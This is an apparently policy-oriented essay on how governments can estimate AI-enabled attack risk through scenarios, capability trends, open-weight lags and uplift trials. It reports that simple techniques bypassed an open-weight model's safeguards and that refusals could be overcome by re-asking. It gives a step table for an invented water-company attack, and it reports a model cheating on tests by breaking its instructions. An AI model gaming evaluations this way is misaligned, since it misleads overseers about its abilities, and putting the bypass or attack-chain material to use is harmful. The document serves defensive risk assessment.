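Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030. The organisers favoured extreme cases because these are more challenging and governments tend to neglect them. They thought it highly unlikely that people would control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are hoping for that outcome.

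Some of the most useful results came from the less dramatic scenarios. Participants who discussed AI Stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. One worry in the discussion of Precarious Precipice was that people would forget how to do automated work by hand. Losing those skills would make the water company in the British risk register more vulnerable, since its staff may have to run the pumps manually during an attack.

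The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The exercise can't show that superintelligence is likely, since the organisers put it into the scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of it within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide possible policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of the imagined futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The "no regrets" measures include protecting computer systems and recording AI incidents. The bets include emergency "kill switches" for a superintelligence and an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on building one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to start both now, because the cost is modest compared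 with the possible loss. A cautious government would carry out the "no regrets" measures and only prepare the bets.

That is a good argument for writing an emergency plan, which is cheap. It is a weaker argument for imposing a moratorium, which could be very expensive if the danger didn't exist. Comparing C with L also isn't enough, because p and e matter. For example, a kill switch that a superintelligence could easily disable would avert very little.

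### Turning a story into something testable

GO-Science encourages departments to use its futures as a starting point for narrower scenarios. Departments could write terrorism scenarios as pre-mortems, which assume that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

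Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They borrowed these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. A fixed threshold prevents later arguments about whether an attack was big enough to count.

He also predicted that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers. This prediction is hard to disprove, because it fails only if the attackers use a closed model with good safeguards, and few people would call the safeguards good after a successful attack. Testing it would require defining "poorly safeguarded" in advance, perhaps as having protections that outside testers can get round within a day.

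The nine predictions concern how the first attack may happen, so a decade without one would neither confirm nor refute them. Casper hopes the work will help prevent the attack or, failing that, help people have a better-informed discussion afterwards about preventing another. To learn something sooner, governments need scenarios whose individual steps they can check before an attack.

*Dark Speculation* includes a short example of a scenario set out in steps. It starts from the premise that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one are mostly different people, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. The example names an attacker and an AI system and lists what each does, in order. An analyst can look for evidence on each part, for instance by checking how often a lack of skill stopped past plots.

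The scenario format comes from insurance. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could then estimate the loss from a particular attack before anyone knew how likely it was.

An exercise's conclusion also depends on which attack it imagines. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke argue that AI makes worst-case attacks more severe but has only a moderate effect on more likely ones. If they are right, a government that studies only the worst case will overestimate how much AI adds to an ordinary plot.

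To make a scenario testable, its writers should name the attacker, list the steps, and say what each step requires and what officials would expect to observe. The table does this for an invented criminal group that uses AI to attack a water company. The probabilities are also invented, and each one applies only if all the previous steps have succeeded.

| Step | What it requires | What officials could observe | Probability |
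|---|---|---|---|
| The group gets a capable AI model | Safeguards that are weak or easy to remove | Safety tests of available models | 0.8 |
| It gets into the company's office network | A weakness in the software or a mistake by staff | Break-ins at similar companies | 0.5 |
| It reaches the control systems | A link between the two networks | Inspections of the networks | 0.5 |
| It disrupts the equipment | Knowledge of how the plant works | Tests of AI on model plants | 0.4 |
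| Staff fail to stop it in time | Poor monitoring | Results of security drills | 0.5 |
| The company can't supply water by hand | Too few trained engineers | Results of manual drills | 0.6 |

A table like this gives people something specific to disagree about. A sceptic who thinks the whole scenario is fantasy has to say which step would fail, and an inspector may be able to check whether it would.

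### Multiplying the steps

The probability that one attempt succeeds is the product of the six figures:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4%

A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. In this scenario, each step is at least 40% likely, but the attack fails more than 97 times in 100.

But attackers can try more than once. If there are fifty independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.976 to the power of 50, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. The p in the rule for action covers a whole period, not a single attempt, so a government that used 2.4% would seriously underestimate the threat. With five attempts, the figure would be only 11%. AI could therefore greatly increase the danger by making attempts cheaper, and so more numerous, even if it made none of them more likely to succeed.

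The result is sensitive to small errors. If every step is ten percentage points less likely than in the table, the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.7%, and if every step is ten points more likely, it rises to 6.8%. Over fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 29% in the first case and 97% in the second. Few experts could claim to know such probabilities to within ten points, and asking them for estimates creates other problems.

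The steps may also be correlated. Suppose half of the groups that try are skilled and half are not. A skilled group has probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 of getting into the office network, reaching the control systems and disrupting the equipment, while an unskilled group has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. But a group that has got into the office network is probably skilled, so its chance of reaching the control systems is 0.68, not 0.5. Allowing for this correlation raises the overall chance per attempt to 5.4%, more than double the original figure. Analysts will underestimate the overall chance in this way if they estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded.

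Correlation between attempts has a different effect. Suppose all the water companies use the same equipment, which has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. Each attempt has a 24% chance of success if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. The average chance of success is still 2.4%, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts drops from 70% to about 10%. If the flaw does exist, however, the country should expect about twelve successful attacks instead of one or two, and a plan that assumes one damaged water company at a time would be useless.

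Another reason real attempts are rarely independent is that people learn from them. Attackers can copy a method that worked, and defenders can repair the weakness it used.

The calculation also covers only one way of attacking the company. If the same group could try three unrelated routes, each with a 2.4% chance of success, its overall chance would be about 7%. Analysts can easily leave out routes without noticing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, people put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When several major causes were removed, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Security analysts working from a neat diagram of an attack may similarly overlook what it leaves out.

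### How imagining an attack affects judgement

People are often surprised by figures such as 2.4% because added detail makes a story more convincing, even though it can only make the story less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

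Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world politics. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The second estimate should have been lower, but it was more than three times as high because the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

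Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of people had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many people out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made the error. Analysts might get better answers by asking how many of 100 similar attacks would get past each step.

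Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even if the person learns nothing new. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. A few years later, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that imagining could also affect behaviour. Among American homeowners who had imagined enjoying the benefits of cable television, 47% later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had heard about the benefits. A minister who spends a day in an imagined blackout might become more willing to pay for backup equipment without any new evidence that a blackout is coming.

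Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those given familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. Exercises could therefore make governments worry too much about blackouts, which are easy to picture, and too little about slow or strange failures. People may underestimate AI's benefits for the same reason. GO-Science reported that members of the public who discussed the first British scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

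For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts. He asked them to estimate the probability of several possible futures for a country, such as Canada staying together or breaking up, and to imagine in detail how each might come about. The futures covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise they added up to much more, because the experts raised their estimates for the futures they had pictured without lowering the others enough. Open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

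None of these experiments was about AI, and officials with time and good data may do better than students answering a questionnaire. But good data on speculative threats is scarce, so there is less to correct a vivid impression. Making experts' probabilities add up to 100% would help, though it won't work with overlapping scenarios like those of GO-Science. *Dark Speculation* recommends that the people who write the stories not be the ones who estimate the probabilities. Critics also worry that governments can use imagined futures to justify exceptional powers.

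### Whether exercises improve plans

Some evidence also favours scenarios. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which people who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. It is compatible with Tetlock's result, since someone can become aware of more possible futures and still give each too high a probability.

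Scenarios can also affect decisions. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-term investments in transport. Those who used several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible options afterwards. But the experts' opinion of an investment also depended on how well it did in the scenario they had used, so a government that studies a single future may plan only for that future.

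Pre-mortems seem to reduce overconfidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. The people who imagined that the plan had failed, and then explained why, lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. This is useful if the plan is too optimistic, as plans often are, but the experiment could not show whether the reasons people gave were correct.

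These studies measured what people thought. It is much harder to find out whether exercises improve results in an emergency, because no government faces the same attack twice, once with practice and once without. The best evidence comes from exercises, such as Cygnus, that a real disaster later tested. Cygnus's organisers correctly found that Britain was unprepared for a severe pandemic, including in social care, but the government had still not carried out most of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. The exercise also began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic, when the disease was already widespread, so participants practised coping with huge numbers of sick people but not containing the virus.

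## Extrapolating from what AI systems can do today

A scenario exercise may find that an attack would fail at some step because today's AI isn't good enough, but that finding holds only until the AI improves. Capability evaluations test how well AI systems do set tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Governments can run the same tests on successive models to estimate when AI will be able to complete that step. This helps them estimate p in the rule for action, but only in part, because an attack also requires someone to carry it out.

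### How test results become a forecast

Testers give successive models the same tasks, fit a trend to the results, extend it to a later date and state the forecast's margin of error. They first need a scale on which steady progress looks steady. A percentage score is a poor choice because it can't go above 100, so it flattens out near the top even if the models are still improving.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. For each model, it estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

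If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the forecast is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is today's horizon, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Choosing d is difficult. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which covers 228 software and research tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, so a forecaster has to decide whether the recent pace will last.

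### Extending the British government's figures by a year

In its June 2026 scenarios, GO-Science cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, equivalent to doubling about every 3.1 months.

Another year at that pace would double the horizon 3.9 more times, multiplying it by 15. In February 2027, the best models would complete half of the tasks that take a person 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

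A trend drawn through two points depends heavily on both. The government's starting point looks about right, since METR gives horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for the March and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. But METR's earlier set of tasks had put the November version at 8.5 minutes, and starting from that figure would lengthen the doubling time to 3.6 months. The 3.5- and 3.6-minute figures also show that the horizon had hardly changed for months before the government's starting point, and measuring from March 2023 instead gives a doubling time of 4.6 months.

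The second point, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for it. The test has few very long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expects to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

The statistician William Fithian raises a subtler problem with the scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The government's starting point of 4 minutes is within that range, which might make progress look faster than it was. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, was already past that range, with a horizon of an hour. Going from there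 to 12 hours took a year, a doubling every 3.3 months, so the low starting point explains little of the speed.

The table extends the trend to February 2027 at three rates. The last column uses a stricter standard of 80% success. It starts from the horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, and assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

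| Doubling time | Horizon at 50% success | Range, if the true starting point was 5.3 to 66 hours | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (the government's two figures) | 180 hours | 80–990 hours | 24 hours |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 83 hours | 37–455 hours | 13 hours |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 44 hours | 19–240 hours | 8 hours |

A forecast for February 2027 should therefore put the length of task that AI systems can complete at anywhere from half a working week to about six months of work at a 50% success rate, and at about one to three working days at 80%. Quoting only the 180-hour figure leaves out both the width of the 50% range and the 80% estimate.

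Which standard to use depends on the attack. If failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, attackers can keep trying, so even a success rate well below 50% is dangerous. But if an attack has six stages that must all work the first time, a model that succeeds at each stage 50% of the time completes 1.6% of attacks, while one that succeeds 80% of the time completes 26%.

Newer results test the first eight months of the forecast. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 12 hours in February, the three-month doubling time gives 73 hours by October, and the 131-day one gives 44, which is closer to a working week. This isn't decisive, because METR had added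 much longer tasks in the meantime and still put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) helps explain how both results could be right. It allows for errors in the human completion times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A government can therefore trust METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving more than its estimate of how good AI is now.

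### Progress on cyberattacks

AI systems' hacking ability follows a different trend from their software engineering ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026) applies METR's method to tasks such as breaking into systems. It finds that the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about 3 hours on hacking tasks, compared with 12 hours on software tasks. Doubling every 5.7 months multiplies the horizon by 4.3 in a year, whereas the software trend multiplies it by 15. A government that applied the software trend to cyberattacks would therefore start from too high a horizon and also overestimate the next year's growth by a factor of more than three.

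The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its own estimates of the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two models from that spring, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend.

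AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses planted in them. In "The Last Ones", the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026, and was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

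The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measures narrower skills. One of its tests asks models to turn a known flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The most severe exploits let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. NIST reports that the most capable models achieved this in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, achieved it in none. A score averaged across skills could easily hide that gap, which would matter to an attacker who needed this one.

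### How long defenders have

Who can use a capability matters as much as whether it exists. A developer can monitor and ban the users of a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Defenders therefore have a warning period between the release of the best closed models and the release of open-weight models that match them.

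In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch combines the results of many cyber tests into one index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). GLM-5.3 was therefore about where the closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

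Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was 4 months on 70 short tasks and nearly 7 months on the ranges, which require a model to sustain a long attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported in December 2026 that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The gap may be shorter on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

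If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, they will match the October 2026 leaders, which scored 171, by about spring 2027. That delay is long enough to fix flaws in software that updates itself, but not to replace the control equipment in a water system. Defenders have to start such slow work before any model has the dangerous capability, so they need a forecast of when one will have it as well as an estimate of the delay.

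Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace its equipment, and the attack it fears requires a cyber horizon four times as long as today's best, which is two doublings away. If each doubling takes 4.7 months, a closed model will reach that horizon in about 9 months and an open-weight model in about 16, two months before the company finishes. At the long-run rate of 9.8 months per doubling, an open-weight model will take about 26 months, eight more than the company needs. At either rate, if the company waits to start until a closed model shows the capability, it will finish nearly a year after an open-weight model has it.

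For some flaws, defenders have even less time than this delay suggests. The developers of Firefox, a web browser, publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders in this case had no more time than it took to ship the update.

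Experts disagree about whether restricting the best models is still worthwhile. Uren (2026), in a newsletter on the website Lawfare, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over access to Mythos moot. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), counters that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Restriction therefore seems to give defenders extra months but not permanent safety, and its value depends on how many of the flaws people fix in that time.

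Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a rival product, so this is not a neutral test, but AISI likewise found that safeguards were only a minor obstacle in its tests of other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

### From capability to threat

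A model that can complete a test attack is not the same thing as a threat, for several reasons that pull in different directions.

When a model passes nearly everything on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. This is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are getting harder to measure. Such a test can falsely reassure people because scores stop rising, or alarm them because nobody can rule out the top of the confidence interval.

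The test networks are also easier to attack than real ones. The early AISI ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. In a hypothetical case, a model completes the 32-step attack 60% of the time without defenders. If defenders had a 1% chance of stopping it at each step, it would succeed 43% of the time, but if they had a 10% chance, it would succeed only 2% of the time. The range result would be 60% in both cases. AISI has since built three ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on them, but neither completed the hardest.

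On the other hand, tests often understate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, so the institute also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly. Spending more on running a model can also raise its score. On the ranges, scores were still rising when models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that they read and write. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At 5.7 months per doubling, that equals ten months of progress. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, which attackers would get as well.

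Test scores can overstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. A model that finds the answer to an exercise without doing the hacking has not shown that it can hack, although its willingness to break rules is also a concern.

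These tests don't measure intent. Epoch AI reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence that a lack of skill was not the only thing holding attackers back. They may have lacked a motive or a way to profit, or OpenAI's safeguards may have worked. It is weaker evidence about an open-weight model with the same skills, because that model would lack those safeguards.

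Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what else an analyst needs. They calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as:

expected harm = N × P × h × s

N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that each succeeds, h the harm per success, and s a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's own service, lower for one restricted to trusted users, and possibly higher for one with open weights. They note that a range result does not directly estimate even P for real crime, and that the evidence for s is the weakest in their model.

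Suppose expected harm is proportional to a factor s, which depends on who has access to the model. If s were 0.1 for trusted users and 2 for open weights (invented figures), publishing the weights would raise the expected harm 20-fold without changing the model's test scores. A government that tracked only the scores would miss this increase. It would also need to know how much the model would help a real attacker, which calls for trials comparing people with and without it.

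### How far to trust the trend

People who forecast that the trend would continue have generally done better than people who expected AI to stall, and when they were wrong, it was often because they were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median at 24 in case the faster recent pace continued, and her 80th percentile at about 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, near the top of her range, with months left in the year. In May, Mythos reached the 80% horizon that the median forecast had predicted for December.

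Forecasts of a slowdown have also not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January figures, argued that growth of about 10 times a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Developers had been able to increase spending on this quickly because they started from a low level, but they can't do so once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The argument is sensible and may yet prove right, but METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November is still a rate of 10 times a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in the same month, more than the earlier trend predicted.

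The best argument against the trend is that it measures the wrong thing, not that it will stop. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from the benchmarks were 33 times those that models could actually handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He adds that the gap is growing. METR's own update supports this objection. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and no model reliably met its standards. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that needed judgement.

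This objection probably applies to some parts of a cyberattack more than others. Writing an exploit is like the coding tasks on which AI has improved fastest, because the program either gets into the machine or doesn't, and the model can keep trying until it does. An attacker targeting the grid must also stay hidden in a power company's network for weeks, while deciding which equipment to damage and reacting to engineers who notice something odd. That is more like the work models still do badly. A forecaster could therefore reasonably extend the trend for exploits by a year, but allow much more time for an attack on the grid that runs without human help.

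## Controlled experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, but not how much it would help someone who already has a search engine, textbooks and perhaps a skilled friend. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. They measure it by giving AI to some people and not to others, much as in a drug trial. The results help a government estimate p in the rule for action.

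### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often novices, and randomly assign each person to use either AI or ordinary tools such as internet search. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented than the other. Everyone attempts the same safe proxy for an attack, such as laboratory work with harmless materials or a break-in on a practice network. Graders score the results without knowing who had AI. The researchers calculate the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

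If that range includes zero, the trial has a null result. AI may still have made a difference, but chance could also explain the result.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect of it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this among many problems described by 16 people who run such trials.

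### Why the comparison group matters

Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with a search engine, 20% with an AI model that anyone can already download, and 23% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 points over the older model. A minister who wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs the 18-point figure. A company deciding whether to release the new model can reasonably cite the 3-point figure, since attackers already have the older model.

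If companies always compare a new model only with the previous one, five releases in a row could each add a harmless-looking 3 points, and nobody would report the total of 15. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Comparing AI users with an "internet only" group is no longer simple, because search engines now show AI answers. Researchers have to block these answers to isolate AI's effect, but this leaves the comparison group with worse tools than most people have at home.

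### Trials of planning and knowledge

The best-known early trial, now mainly of historical interest, is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings showed no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and with so few teams only a very large effect would have shown up.

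Amazon later ran a much bigger planning trial on a model it had not yet released, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then added safeguards, after which the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

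Graders also rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases and 68% of the radiological ones. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making people's plans much better than those made with a search engine. But the standard for improvement was so strict that a real gain of 8% of the scale would not have counted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect on a narrower task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their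 odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives the AI group a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The result also covers only writing a protocol, which is easier than carrying one out.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI, mostly models from the first half of 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. However, only some participants were randomly assigned, since ten alternated between working with and without AI.

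### A trial in a real laboratory

Few trials have had people do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure, some with OpenAI's o1 model and some without. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result, but the paper usefully distinguishes gaining knowledge from gaining skill.

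The main evidence on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other half had only the internet.

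The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this gave it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The AI group did better on other measures, including a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less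 weight than the main result.

### What the null result rules out

The interval for the difference in the main measure takes three lines to calculate:

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.38 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 3.81 points

95% interval = −1.38 ± 1.96 × 3.81 = −8.8 to +6.1 points

Under a method better suited to such small counts, the largest uplift compatible with the trial is about 7 percentage points, or seven extra successes per hundred novices. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or almost 22 points, and the result clearly excludes an effect that large.

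The trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, though. It was designed to detect a rise that would have made success 2.15 times as likely, and its interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result rules out that rise in percentage points but not as a ratio, because so few people in either group succeeded.

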